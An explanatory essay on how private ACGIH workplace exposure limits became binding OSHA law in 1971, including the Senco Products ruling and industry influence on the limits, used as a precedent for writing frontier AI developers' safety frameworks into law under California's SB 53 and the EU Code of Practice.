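# The 1971 workplace exposure limits as a precedent for writing AI safety frameworks into law

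## What is a workplace exposure limit, and what is a frontier AI framework?

An occupational exposure limit is the maximum concentration of a chemical allowed in the air a worker breathes, usually averaged over the working day. Germany introduced the first in 1886, according to John Howard's *Setting Occupational Exposure Limits* (2005), and such limits are now common throughout the developed world. In the United States, the best-known list comes from the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association of people who measure and control workplace hazards. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), then a new federal agency, turned most of ACGIH's 1968 list into binding law, and most of those legal limits are still in force.

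A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Developers began publishing them voluntarily in 2023. Two legal regimes of 2025 build on this practice. California's SB 53 is a statute aimed at the largest AI developers, and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In both workplace safety and AI, public authorities gave legal weight to something that had begun as private and voluntary.

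### How an exposure limit works

Limits for gases and vapours are in parts per million (ppm), meaning parts of the substance per million parts of air by volume. Most of them apply to a time-weighted average, which counts each concentration in proportion to the hours that the worker spent in it. OSHA's rule on air contaminants, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* (2016), gives the formula for an eight-hour shift:

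E = (C₁T₁ + C₂T₂ + … + CₙTₙ) ÷ 8

Here E is the exposure for the shift, each C is a concentration and each T is the number of hours at that concentration. The legal limit for n-butyl alcohol, a solvent, is 100 ppm. A worker who spends four hours at 150 ppm and four hours at 50 ppm has an average exposure of (4 × 150 + 4 × 50) ÷ 8 = 100 ppm. The employer has complied because the average does not exceed the limit.

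An eight-hour average can hide short periods of high exposure. One hour at 800 ppm and seven hours in clean air also average 100 ppm. ACGIH's guidance to hygienists limits such peaks. By default, concentrations may rise above three times the average limit for no more than 15 minutes at a time, on at most four occasions a day, and should never exceed five times the limit. The paragraph of OSHA's rule that covers ordinary eight-hour averages has no equivalent limit on peaks.

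For substances that act fast, both bodies use a ceiling value instead, a concentration that exposure must not exceed at any moment. OSHA's ceiling for chlorine is 1 ppm, so a short spell at 2 ppm breaks the rule even if the air is clean for the rest of the day. If no instrument can give an instant reading, the ceiling applies to a 15-minute average. Some substances have an average limit, a ceiling and a higher peak that is allowed for a short time. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the example of a substance with an average limit of 10 ppm, a ceiling of 25 ppm and a peak of 50 ppm. A worker may spend up to ten minutes of the shift between 25 and 50 ppm, provided that lower exposures during the rest of the shift keep the day's average from exceeding 10 ppm.

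When the air contains several chemicals, the employer divides each chemical's concentration by its limit and adds up the fractions, and the total may not exceed 1. To comply with the rule, employers must first try to change the work or the equipment, for example by adding ventilation. They may use respirators only where such changes are not feasible or not enough.

### The recommended limit and the legal one

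ACGIH is a private association, and the word "governmental" in its name reflects its origins. By its own account, its 76 founders met in Washington in June 1938 and came from 24 states, three cities, one university and federal bodies such as the Public Health Service. ACGIH at first limited full membership to two representatives from each government agency, but today anyone who practises in the field can join. A committee on exposure limits began work in 1941, and the association adopted its first list, of 148 limits, in 1946.

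Since 1956 ACGIH has called its recommendations threshold limit values (TLVs). ACGIH's *TLV Chemical Substances Introduction* defines them as the levels of a chemical in the air that ACGIH believes "nearly all workers" could breathe every working day of their careers without harm. ACGIH warns that some people will fall ill at or below a TLV, and that a TLV does not sharply divide healthy workplaces from unhealthy ones.

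*But They Are Not Thresholds* (Roach and Rappaport, 1990) reviewed the human studies that ACGIH cited in the 1976 volume of evidence for its list, and found usable data on 158 groups of people and 70 substances. Of the people exposed at or below the TLV, 17 percent had suffered adverse effects. The figure for the 1986 volume was 14 percent. These percentages are rough, because most groups were small, with a median of ten or eleven people, and the effects ranged from sore eyes to damaged health. But they are hard to reconcile with the claim that the limits protect "nearly all" workers. For n-butyl alcohol, the 1976 recommendation was a ceiling of 50 ppm, although all ten volunteers in an experiment published in 1943 had felt pronounced throat irritation at that concentration.

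A permissible exposure limit (PEL) is an exposure limit that OSHA can legally enforce, even if the number is the same as ACGIH's. As Howard explains, a TLV becomes a PEL when OSHA adopts it, and the new name marks the new legal status. An inspector who measures exposure above the PEL can issue a citation that carries a civil penalty. A TLV has no such force of its own, though OSHA requires a chemical's safety data sheet to list it.

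A substance's legal and recommended limits can become very different over time. For toluene, another solvent, OSHA's *Occupational Exposure Limits* lists a general-industry PEL of 200 ppm, set in 1971, and a TLV of 20 ppm, which ACGIH set in 2006 to protect against early loss of colour vision and against miscarriage. A factory whose air averages 150 ppm of toluene is within the legal limit but at more than seven times the recommended one. Toluene's PEL was not copied from a TLV, however. It is in OSHA's Table Z-2, whose limits came mostly from the American National Standards Institute, according to *Setting a Higher Standard* (2019) in the trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety. Most of the 1968 TLVs went into the larger Table Z-1.

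ACGIH objects to regulators turning its TLVs directly into law. Its *TLV/BEI Position Statement*, which its board adopted in March 2002, describes TLVs as scientific opinion based on health alone. ACGIH's committees do not consider whether an industry can afford to meet a limit or has the equipment to do so, and for some substances no validated method exists for measuring exposure at the recommended level. The committees also do not seek the agreement of employers, unions and other interested parties, as a consensus standards body would. ACGIH therefore wants regulators to treat a TLV as evidence and to complete their own procedures before making it binding. The statement came three decades after OSHA adopted the 1968 list, so it is weak evidence of what ACGIH thought at the time.

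### What a safety framework contains

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. A developer's framework for such systems starts with a list of the risks it covers. These typically include help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model.

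For each risk, the developer then describes a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its existing precautions would no longer be enough. One threshold might be the ability to give a person with basic scientific training real help in making a dangerous pathogen. Evaluations test whether a model is near the threshold. They include sets of expert questions, practical tasks and red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model. The framework pairs each threshold with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or stronger security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also sets out who receives the test results, who can approve a release and who can overrule that approval.

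Anthropic published the first well-known document of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It set out safety levels modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle pathogens. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework. In that first version, OpenAI graded each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and committed to releasing only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. The company's leadership made the release decisions, and its board could reverse them.

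The practice spread from individual companies to much of the industry in May 2024, when 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. Under the commitments, which had no legal force, each company was to choose its own thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it was not to develop or deploy the model at all.

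The PEL for chlorine is one number for every employer in general industry, and an inspector can check it with an air sampler. A capability threshold in a framework is usually a sentence, which may differ from one developer to the next, and a finding that a model has crossed it depends on which tests the developer chose and how it interpreted the results. Schuett and colleagues describe a spectrum of regulation that runs from specific rules to broad principles. Specific rules are easier to enforce and make it clear what companies must do, but they can go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but provide less certainty and cost more to enforce. A PEL is close to the specific end of the spectrum, and a duty to have a framework and follow it is much nearer the other end, although a company can make quite specific promises in the framework itself.

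### Four routes from private rule to law

The simplest way for a public authority to give a private rule legal force is fixed adoption, in which a legislature or agency copies one dated edition of the rule into law. The legal text then stays the same until a public body changes it. The 1971 limits are an example. OSHA took most of them from ACGIH's 1968 list, by way of an earlier set of rules for federal contractors.

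Under moving adoption, the law names the private list and applies whichever edition is current. ACGIH amends its list every year, and Roach and Rappaport found that most changes to existing values were reductions, some of them to a tenth of the earlier figure. The two kinds of adoption can therefore produce very different limits. By 1976 ACGIH recommended a ceiling of 50 ppm for n-butyl alcohol, which a law that tracked the list would have applied, but OSHA's table still allowed an average of 100 ppm in 2016. The drawback of moving adoption is that a private committee can change what the law requires without any decision by a public body. None of the three regimes here tracks an outside list.

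An authority can also order each firm to write its own rule and then hold the firm to it. SB 53 does this by requiring large developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The statute is less strict about outside standards. In *Incentives or Obligations?*, a survey of American state laws for the Future of Privacy Forum, Fryc notes that developers must disclose whether and how far they incorporate national, international or industry-consensus standards.

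The case for leaving the detail to firms depends on their expertise. Schuett and colleagues assume that safety practices are still young, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Because they also assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, they recommend broad principles only with close oversight by regulators and third parties. They expect regulation to rely more on specific rules over time. Someone who accepts their view of developers' expertise but does not expect close oversight has much less reason to favour firm-written rules.

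The remaining route leaves the duty in the statute and treats compliance with an outside text as evidence that a company has met it. American states have tried stronger and weaker versions of this. According to Fryc, Texas gives developers a legal defence if they comply with a recognised risk management framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. A bill in Washington State would go further and presume that a company that follows that framework complies with the statute. Colorado's original AI Act combined routes. It required companies that deploy AI systems to align their risk management with a recognised framework, and offered a defence to those that complied.

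The EU Code of Practice belongs to this last group. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Following the Code is a voluntary way to show that they have done so. A provider that does not sign has the same duties and must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

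## How did a private list of exposure limits become federal law in 1971?

The Department of Labor first made ACGIH's 1968 list binding on companies with federal contracts. Congress then allowed OSHA, part of the same department, to extend the contractors' rules to almost every private employer, and OSHA did so in 1971.

### The rule for federal contractors

The Walsh-Healey Public Contracts Act governs working conditions at companies that sell goods to the federal government. The Labor Department's rule on air contaminants under that Act named an ACGIH pamphlet, "Threshold Limit Values of Airborne Contaminants for 1968". Contractors had to keep workers' exposure within the pamphlet's limits or provide protective equipment. The Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which hears employers' challenges to OSHA citations, quotes the rule in *Senco Products, Inc* (1982).

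The rule made exceptions for some substances, to which it applied standards from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and for mineral dusts, which had a separate table nearly the same as ACGIH's own.

This was a fixed adoption because the rule named a single year's edition. Some states had put threshold limit values into law earlier. New Jersey had a regulation on them from August 1963, replaced it in December 1967, and later replaced it again with values from ACGIH's 1970 list, according to the New Jersey Administrative Code. A government that adopts one year's list can therefore keep its law fairly current by adopting later editions.

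### The two-year shortcut

President Nixon signed the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act) on 29 December 1970, and it took effect on 28 April 1971 (Ede, 1972, *Occupational Safety and Health Legislation*). Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments before adopting it. Section 6(a) of the Act (US Code, *Standards*) lifted that requirement for two years, during which the Secretary of Labor was to adopt two kinds of existing standard "as soon as practicable". He could leave one out only if he determined that it would not improve safety or health for particular employees. If two standards conflicted, he had to choose the one that gave workers the greatest protection.

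One kind was the "national consensus standard". According to Ede, a standard qualified if a nationally recognised standards organisation had adopted it under procedures that gave diverse views a hearing, the people affected had reached substantial agreement on it, and the Secretary had designated it as a consensus standard after consulting other agencies. The other kind was the "established Federal standard", which meant any safety or health standard already in operation that a federal agency had issued or an Act of Congress contained, regardless of how the standard had been developed.

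OSHA adopted ACGIH's list as an established Federal standard. The limits qualified because the contractors' rule had already made them federal law. When OSHA issued its first standards, the Secretary designated only ANSI and National Fire Protection Association standards as consensus standards. Without the contractors' rule, OSHA would have had to show that ACGIH's procedures met the consensus test or go through the full procedure of section 6(b).

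Congress wanted protection in place quickly and thought further public comment was unnecessary. The Senate's report on the bill, quoted by a federal appeals court in *Noblecraft Industries, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor*, named ANSI and the National Fire Protection Association as the two main sources of consensus standards. Because their procedures already gave diverse views a hearing and required substantial agreement, the senators considered it appropriate to skip the normal rulemaking steps. In 1971, OSHA similarly wrote that the purpose of section 6(a) was to establish standards as rapidly as possible, using ones "with which industries are generally familiar" and on which affected people had already had a chance to comment.

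That reasoning fits ANSI's standards better than ACGIH's. ACGIH did invite comments by publishing a yearly notice of intended changes. Stokinger (1969), who chaired the ACGIH committee that set the limits, adds in *Current Problems of Setting Occupational Exposure Standards* that proposed changes stayed on a tentative list for at least two years. But the committee did not have to answer comments or get the agreement of exposed workers. The contractors' rule had turned the committee's recommendations into law, and section 6(a) let OSHA extend that law without considering whether the original procedure had been good enough.

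Stokinger had not expected this. In a talk in October 1968, when Congress was considering an earlier version of the bill, he predicted that the new standards would require a broad consensus, and that probably neither his committee's values nor those of ANSI's predecessor would receive "carte blanche" acceptance.

Congress seems to have meant the adopted standards as a starting point, because the Act let the Secretary use the shortcut for only two years and provided section 6(b) for later changes. Standards made under section 6(b) also had to include warnings such as labels and, where appropriate, protective equipment and medical examinations, whereas most of the 1971 exposure limits were only numbers in a table. However, limits adopted within the two years remained law afterward, and the Act set no date by which OSHA had to review them.

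### The texts of May and August 1971

OSHA published its first body of standards on 29 May 1971. The Secretary, J. D. Hodgson, had signed it on 27 April, the day before the Act took effect. The document added a new Part 1910 to the Code of Federal Regulations. It covered subjects from ladders and fire extinguishers to laundry machinery, and its rules on air contaminants filled only a few pages. Most of the standards were to apply from 27 August. OSHA allowed the 90 days so that employers and workers could learn what the standards were, but it gave contractors no extra time for rules that already bound them.

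The May version of the air contaminant rule closely followed the contractors' rule. It still cited an ACGIH pamphlet and still required employers to ensure that excessive exposures "shall be avoided", or to provide protective equipment. But OSHA now cited the 1970 edition instead of the 1968 one, and it printed the limits in three tables:

- Table G-1 listed ACGIH's limits for gases, vapours, fumes and other substances.
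- Table G-2 had 21 entries from ANSI, including benzene, formaldehyde, lead, mercury and toluene.
- Table G-3 covered mineral dusts such as silica, asbestos and coal dust.

ACGIH supplied by far the largest share of the limits. Stokinger counted 414 substances in its 1968 list, leaving out dusts and gases that ACGIH regarded as largely inert. Where ACGIH and ANSI both had a limit for a substance, the ANSI one applied. The two limits could differ in form as well as in number. For benzene, ACGIH's 1967 list set a ceiling of 25 ppm, while ANSI's standard set an eight-hour average of 10 ppm but allowed peaks of up to 50 ppm for ten minutes.

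On 13 August, two weeks before most of the standards were to apply, OSHA replaced the whole air contaminant rule in the Code of Federal Regulations. It said the purpose was "greater intelligibility and accuracy". It again took no public comment, this time adding that comment was unnecessary for such amendments. The new version no longer mentioned ACGIH's pamphlet. It required that exposures "shall not exceed" the limits in its printed tables, which OSHA later renamed Z-1, Z-2 and Z-3, and employers had to comply.

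The August version also returned to the older edition of the list. Most of its ACGIH values came from the 1968 table, according to OSHRC. Cyanogen (a toxic gas), the insecticide endosulfan and diethylene triamine (an industrial chemical) were in the May table but not the August one, which left them without limits. OSHA did not explain the omissions. A likely reason is that the contractors' rule named the 1968 edition, so only that edition was an established Federal standard. OSHA could use the shortcut to copy the old list but not to update it. By the time the limits took effect, ACGIH had issued two newer editions.

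### What happened to ACGIH's advice

ACGIH objected to the legal use of its values well before its 2002 position statement. ACGIH's *Threshold Limit Values for 1967* (1967) calls the values inappropriate for legislative codes and "recommends against such use". Two years later, ACGIH (1969) still considered the values inappropriate for legal codes, but it dropped the recommendation and acknowledged that governments might use them anyway. In both years, it said that a government using the list should preserve the intent of the preface, which explained how to apply the values, and should provide for keeping the list current.

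OSHA kept some of this advice and left out much of the rest. The table compares the 1967 and 1969 booklets with the rule of August 1971.

| ACGIH's advice | OSHA's rule of August 1971 |
|---|---|
| Treat most limits as guides, and not as fine lines between safe and dangerous air | Exposure "shall not exceed" the limit |
| Let only people trained in industrial hygiene interpret the limits | A hygienist or other qualified person must approve control equipment, but has no role in interpreting the limits |
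| Restrict short peaks above an average limit | No restriction on peaks for the averages in Table G-1 |
| Use judgement where heat or long overtime adds to the strain on workers | No adjustment |
| Keep exposures as low as is practical (1969) | Any exposure up to the limit complies |
| Note which substances can enter through the skin, and which need a ceiling | The tables keep both labels |
| Keep the list current | No provision for updates |

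Some of these omissions made the rule harder on employers. Stokinger had complained in 1968 that factory inspectors and lawyers read the limits as sharp dividing lines, which he thought exposed industry to "undue jeopardy". He pointed out that a single measurement above an average limit did not prove that anyone had been harmed. OSHA's rule partly met this concern by averaging exposure over the shift, but it had no margin above the average. There is a practical argument for OSHA's choice, because an inspector cannot easily enforce a limit that is only a guide, and an employer needs to know whether it has complied.

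Other omissions weakened protection for workers. An employer could comply with OSHA's rule while allowing short peaks that ACGIH advised against. The employer could also ignore ACGIH's advice to keep exposures as low as practical, which ACGIH gave even though it did not expect serious injury at the limit. The rule also had no provision for updates, which affected every substance on the list.

### The mixture formula and *Senco Products*

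OSHA did take one piece of technical guidance from the back of ACGIH's pamphlet, the formula for mixtures. ACGIH included it because two exposures that are each within their limits may be harmful together. In the notation of the August rule:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

Each L is the limit for one substance, and the total must not exceed 1. Suppose a worker breathes two solvents at 60 ppm and 50 ppm, and each has a limit of 100 ppm. Each exposure is legal on its own, but 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so the employer has violated the rule. OSHA's example in the Code of Federal Regulations had acetone at 50 percent of its limit, 2-butanone at 22.5 percent and toluene at 20 percent. The total is 0.925, which is legal.

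The formula assumes that the chemicals' effects add up. ACGIH told hygienists to assume this "in the absence of information to the contrary". If there was good reason to believe that the substances acted independently, for example by harming different organs, the mixture ordinarily exceeded its limit only if one substance exceeded its own. Under this exception, the exposure to 60 ppm and 50 ppm would be acceptable, because neither fraction is above 1. OSHA printed the formula in August 1971 but omitted ACGIH's exception.

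This omission came before the Review Commission after OSHA inspected Senco Products in May 1979. OSHA cited the company for exposing several employees to a mixture of methyl ethyl ketone, xylene and acetone above the combined limit. Section 6(a) allowed OSHA to reword the standards it adopted, but not to change their substance. Senco argued that the formula was invalid because OSHA had changed its substance, first by making an advisory formula mandatory and second by removing the exception. An administrative law judge agreed with the first point and dismissed the case.

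In October 1982 a majority of the Commission reversed the dismissal, holding that OSHA had taken its rule from the contractors' rule, not directly from ACGIH's pamphlet. The contractors' rule referred to the "concentrations" in the pamphlet, and the majority read this to include the appendix, which gave a formula for calculating limits for mixtures. Since the contractors' rule was mandatory, the formula had been mandatory before OSHA adopted it. The majority relied on a federal appeals court's decision in *Deering Milliken v. Marshall* (1980), which had called it irrelevant whether ACGIH meant its values only as advice.

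Senco had more success with the missing exception. By the same reasoning, if the contractors' rule included the appendix, it also included the exception, and OSHA had no power to remove it under section 6(a). The majority held that OSHA could not enforce the formula against mixtures whose effects are not additive. It left the formula in force for additive mixtures, because the exception would not have helped employers who used them. The record contained no evidence on whether the effects of Senco's three solvents were additive, so the Commission sent the case back for a finding. OSHA's 1971 example had applied the formula to acetone and 2-butanone (another name for methyl ethyl ketone), but an example in a rule is not evidence of how the solvents affect the body.

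Chairman Rowland dissented and would have thrown out the citation. He thought that a reasonable employer reading the contractors' rule would have looked up the limit for each substance without realising that an appendix on mixtures was binding. He noted that OSHA's text of May 1971 did not mention mixtures either. He also objected to the majority's solution because the printed formula applied to every mixture, and in his view the Commission was restoring a limitation that the Secretary had deleted.

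## How much of the list did industry write?

ACGIH's committee chose the limits in the 1968 list, and employees of Dow and DuPont began drafting limits for the committee only in the 1970s. But the committee depended on companies for much of its evidence, discussed some limits with them before deciding, and accepted reports that outsiders could not check. Nobody has counted how many of the 1968 values these practices affected. *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values* (Castleman and Ziem, 1988) contains the best-known count of industry's contributions, but it is based on the 1986 edition of ACGIH's evidence.

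### A committee without its own data

Before 1971, state and local agencies were responsible for controlling most workplace hazards in the United States, but they had few staff and little laboratory equipment. University specialists relied on companies for research money and access to factories. Companies therefore held most of the information about workers' exposures and illnesses, and no law required them to share it. ACGIH's committee members were volunteers. Even in the 1980s, the committee's budget was $30,000 a year, mostly spent on travel and hotels for meetings.

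The committee asked companies for data every year, with poor results. In 1964 its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, a toxicologist at the Public Health Service, tried to prompt them with a notice of intended changes. Several companies sent data, which led to 9 of that year's 23 new limits. Stokinger wrote to the Manufacturing Chemists' Association that he found this encouraging, because he could not recall industry volunteering a significant amount of data in the previous 13 years.

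In a talk to doctors in October 1968, Stokinger said that the TLVs "are industry's values". He doesn't seem to have meant that companies chose the numbers, because his next sentence was another complaint, that industry did not produce nearly enough data for setting limits on new substances. He thought companies had the sole responsibility for studying their own products, because the government could not build enough laboratories to do it for them. When he reviewed the record in 1965, he found that only seven American chemical companies had contributed significantly to the basic data for new limits, and only two of those had made major contributions, a situation he called "pathetic".

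Although the committee was short of company data, companies could still influence its limits by choosing what to disclose. In *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) quote minutes from September 1966 in which a DuPont safety subcommittee stressed the importance of reporting data that ACGIH could use, especially where DuPont felt that a TLV was "too low", meaning too strict. The minutes do not show that DuPont withheld anything. But if a company mainly reports evidence against strict limits, the committee will get a one-sided picture even if every report is accurate.

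Fear of lawsuits also discouraged disclosure. The Industrial Hygiene Foundation, whose members were companies, offered to collect workplace health data anonymously. In 1968 the committee invited companies to use this service. The Industrial Medical Association had already worried that injured workers' lawyers could subpoena the documents. Stokinger later said the committee got little of value this way.

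### Unpublished reports behind the 1986 limits

Castleman and Ziem read the 1986 edition of ACGIH's volume of evidence, the *Documentation*, which covered just under 600 chemicals. Where it cited an unpublished communication from a company, they judged whether that information was important in setting the limit or in deciding whether the chemical caused cancer. They judged it important for 89 substances, and for another 15 it was the only evidence ACGIH had. These 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the list. Castleman and Ziem had no fixed rule for what counted as important, and they expected other experts to produce slightly different lists.

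Castleman and Ziem then looked for the original documents. They used the replies to a 1985 request by the New Jersey Department of Health, which had asked ACGIH and the companies for references on 67 substances. They also searched the committee's old files at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal research agency for workplace hazards. They found written copies of far less than half of the material. Dow received requests about 33 chemicals and sent nothing on any of them. Stokinger told Castleman and Ziem that some of the information had come only by telephone. For 25 of the 89 substances, ACGIH had not disclosed which company its source worked for.

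The evidence was sometimes weaker than ACGIH's summary suggested. For zinc stearate, a powder used in making rubber, ACGIH cited industry observations that many years of breathing the dust had caused no harm. B.F. Goodrich, the company that made this claim, had discarded the letter containing it and told the health department that nobody had made an organised study of the exposed workers. For dicyclopentadienyl iron, ACGIH reported that a DuPont experiment on six rats had caused no deaths. According to DuPont's own report, all six also had testicular atrophy. It is unclear whether DuPont ever told the committee about the atrophy.

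These findings concern the 1986 limits, many of which ACGIH set or revised after 1968. Fifteen of the 1986 limits rested only on company reports. Among the reports with dates, only those from Shell (1958 and 1965) and one from Dow (1964) are old enough to have influenced the 1968 list.

The most direct company involvement also came after the 1968 list. In 1970 the Dow toxicologist V. K. Rowe became a "liaison member" of the committee, with his colleague Theodore Torkelson as his alternate. James Morgan of DuPont joined in 1972. The committee made these men mainly responsible for drafting the case for limits on their own employers' products. In their later article, Castleman and Ziem counted more than 40 Dow products assigned to Torkelson, and 20 DuPont products assigned to Morgan and another DuPont employee. This was a serious conflict of interest, but it cannot explain the numbers that OSHA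 took from the 1968 list. Dow's role before 1970 was smaller. It gave the committee unpublished data on at least five to ten products and commented on drafts.

### What is known about the 1968 values

Stokinger's 1968 talk is the best overall source on the list that OSHA copied. He classified the main evidence for 414 of its limits.

| Main evidence | Limits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experience in industrial plants | 157 | 38% |
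| Analogy with other substances | 101 | 24% |
| Long-term inhalation tests on animals | 83 | 20% |
| Experiments on human volunteers | 45 | 11% |
| Other animal tests | 28 | 7% |

The 38 percent is the share of limits based on industrial experience, by which Stokinger meant medical surveillance and studies of disease among workers. Government or university researchers had carried out and published some of this work, so the figure is not the share that companies wrote. Companies also influenced the other categories, because they ran animal tests. Almost a quarter of the limits had no direct evidence, and the committee had inferred them from what it knew about other substances.

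Castleman and Ziem list eleven unpublished reports of industrial experience dated 1968 or earlier. In one from 1966, a Shell hygienist wrote that many years of work at 100 ppm of sec-butyl alcohol, a solvent, had caused no difficulties. An early date does not prove that a report influenced the 1968 limit, since the committee could have first used it in a later revision.

There is better evidence that the committee consulted industry about existing limits. Stokinger said that for beryllium, quartz, uranium and vanadium pentoxide, the committee reviewed published data and then took the action "mutually agreed upon by industry" and ACGIH in correspondence. For chromates, committee representatives spent a day with the industry's doctors and hygienists. In 1950, investigators had found up to 29 times as much lung cancer as expected among chromate workers exposed above the limit. The industry had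 since reduced exposures to the limit, and no new cases had appeared. Stokinger concluded that the limit was probably satisfactory but warned that ten years was probably too short to be certain about cancer.

Vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC, is the clearest case of company objections keeping a limit high. The limit was 500 ppm. In 1961 Torkelson published animal tests that found effects at 100 ppm, and recommended a limit of 50. A scientist at the oil company Esso urged the committee to adopt that figure, and the committee proposed it. In early 1966 Stokinger met 50 company representatives at the Industrial Hygiene Foundation in Pittsburgh, who told him that 50 ppm "may be too low". The committee postponed the change, and Stokinger recorded that Torkelson himself had suggested waiting for more experience. The 1968 list therefore kept 500 ppm, which became the first federal limit.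 In 1974 it emerged that vinyl chloride workers had died of angiosarcoma, a liver cancer, and that the gas had caused similar tumours in animals at 50 ppm. OSHA cut its limit to 1 ppm that year.

Industry did not always agree internally or get its way. One example is tetraethyl lead, then a petrol additive. In 1963 ACGIH set a limit of 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre of air (mg/m³), relying mainly on industry representatives' statements that the Ethyl Corporation kept to this level without apparent harm to its workers. In 1967 Robert Kehoe, the lead industry's most prominent medical expert, told Stokinger that he would not risk exposing workers to that concentration. But he asked the committee to drop its limits for tetraethyl lead and a related additive "with the least possible fanfare" rather than make them stricter.

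The committee refused and announced in January 1968 that it was considering lower limits. On 1 April a DuPont employee told the committee, probably by telephone, that average exposures above the current limit had not raised the lead in workers' urine significantly above a high normal level. At its meeting over the next two days, the committee decided to raise the limit to 0.10 mg/m³. ACGIH formally adopted the increase in 1970, but OSHA used the 1968 list, so workers kept the stricter limit in this case.

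Stokinger described the committee behind the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) limits as "dominated by industrial representatives", so industry may have had more direct control over the limits OSHA took from ANSI than over those it took from ACGIH. Yet that committee's benzene limit, 10 ppm, was stricter than the one set by ACGIH, whose committee was made up largely of officials and academics. ACGIH proposed adopting the 10 ppm figure in 1968 but did not do so until 1977.

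### Arsenic

Arsenic is the best-documented case of a confidential company report helping to defend a limit that then became law. ACGIH's limit in 1947 was 100 micrograms per cubic metre (µg/m³). In 1948, Hill and Faning published strong evidence of lung and skin cancer among workers at a factory that made arsenic sheep dip, where median concentrations in the air ranged from 71 to 696 µg/m³. That same year, ACGIH raised its limit to 500 µg/m³ without giving a reason.

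ACGIH first published its evidence for the higher limit in 1962, citing the "subsequent experience" of the American Smelting and Refining Company (Asarco). Its source was a confidential report by Asarco's medical director, Pinto. When Stokinger received the report in 1961, he told Pinto that such a "clean bill of health" was surprising, given the many suggestions of a link between arsenic and lung cancer. The report gave the committee a reason to keep the higher limit, but it came too late to explain why the committee had raised the limit in 1948, and Castleman and Ziem found no record of the original reason.

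Pinto published his results in 1963. He had divided the workers at an Asarco smelter into those with and without arsenic exposure, and both groups had more lung cancer than men in Washington State as a whole. This would suggest a cause other than arsenic if the second group had really been unexposed, but those men averaged 0.13 milligrams of arsenic per litre of urine, within the range of averages at the sheep-dip factory (0.09 to 0.24). Pinto later conceded that his comparison group had been exposed to low levels of arsenic. NIOSH read his study as showing an increase in lung cancer deaths, contrary to his own conclusion, and in 1974 other researchers confirmed the hazard at the same smelter.

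In 1971 OSHA copied its legal limit for arsenic, 500 µg/m³, from the 1968 list. In 1975 it proposed to reduce the limit to 4 µg/m³. While companies were contesting the proposal, ACGIH adopted new limits for arsenic trioxide of 50 µg/m³ in smelters and 250 µg/m³ elsewhere. Officials at NIOSH and OSHA resented this because they thought it helped the companies' case. OSHA wrote that the detailed basis for ACGIH's figures was "not clear on the record", and in 1978 it set a final limit of 10 µg/m³, one-fiftieth of the 1971 limit.

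### Limits that matched existing exposures

Industry could also influence the list without sending the committee anything, if the committee set limits at levels that factories already met. Roach and Rappaport looked for evidence of this in the published studies that ACGIH cited.

Of the 488 limits in 1976, ACGIH based 225 at least partly on human experience. Roach and Rappaport searched for the published studies behind these 225 limits and stopped once they had 80 percent of the studies. They excluded every study in which the exposure, the number of people or the frequency of harm was unclear. This left the 158 data sets, some of them for exposures above the limits. The finding that 17 percent of people suffered adverse effects comes only from groups exposed at or below the limits.

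That average combines very different groups. Effects occurred in 53 percent of people where the limit was meant to prevent irritation and in 15 percent where it was meant to prevent damage to health. One group of 1,182 people exposed to tetryl, an explosive, makes up 44 percent of the total, and only 4 percent of them were affected. Without that group, the overall figure would be about 27 percent. The same group is in the 1986 data, where leaving it out would raise the figure from 14 to about 20 percent.

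Roach and Rappaport next tested whether the limits matched the levels at which harm began. If the committee had set each limit just below that level, then for any chemical, people exposed at twice the limit should generally suffer harm more often than people exposed at half of it. They measured such relationships with r², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for. An r² of 0 means no straight-line relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

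| Relationship | 1976 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure as a multiple of the limit, and share of people harmed | 0.005 | 0.17 |
| The limit, and the exposures reported in the cited studies | 0.26 | 0.61 |

In 1976, then, how far a group's exposure was above or below the limit had almost no relation to how many of its members were harmed. The limits were much more closely related to the concentrations researchers had measured. A typical limit was within a factor of two of the average exposure in the cited studies. Roach and Rappaport suggest that the committee chose levels it considered realistic for industry at the time. They quote a 1968 paper in which Stokinger praised limits based on a decade or two of industrial experience as "realistic" and as avoiding the large safety factors that led to "wasteful over-engineering of plant processes".

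The correlations could also arise without industry influence. If a good study finds no harm among workers at 50 ppm, a careful committee might set the limit at 50 ppm, matching the measured exposure. Chemicals also differ greatly in toxicity. Researchers study mercury at much lower concentrations than acetone, and any sensible limit for mercury is much lower too. This alone would produce some correlation between limits and exposures.

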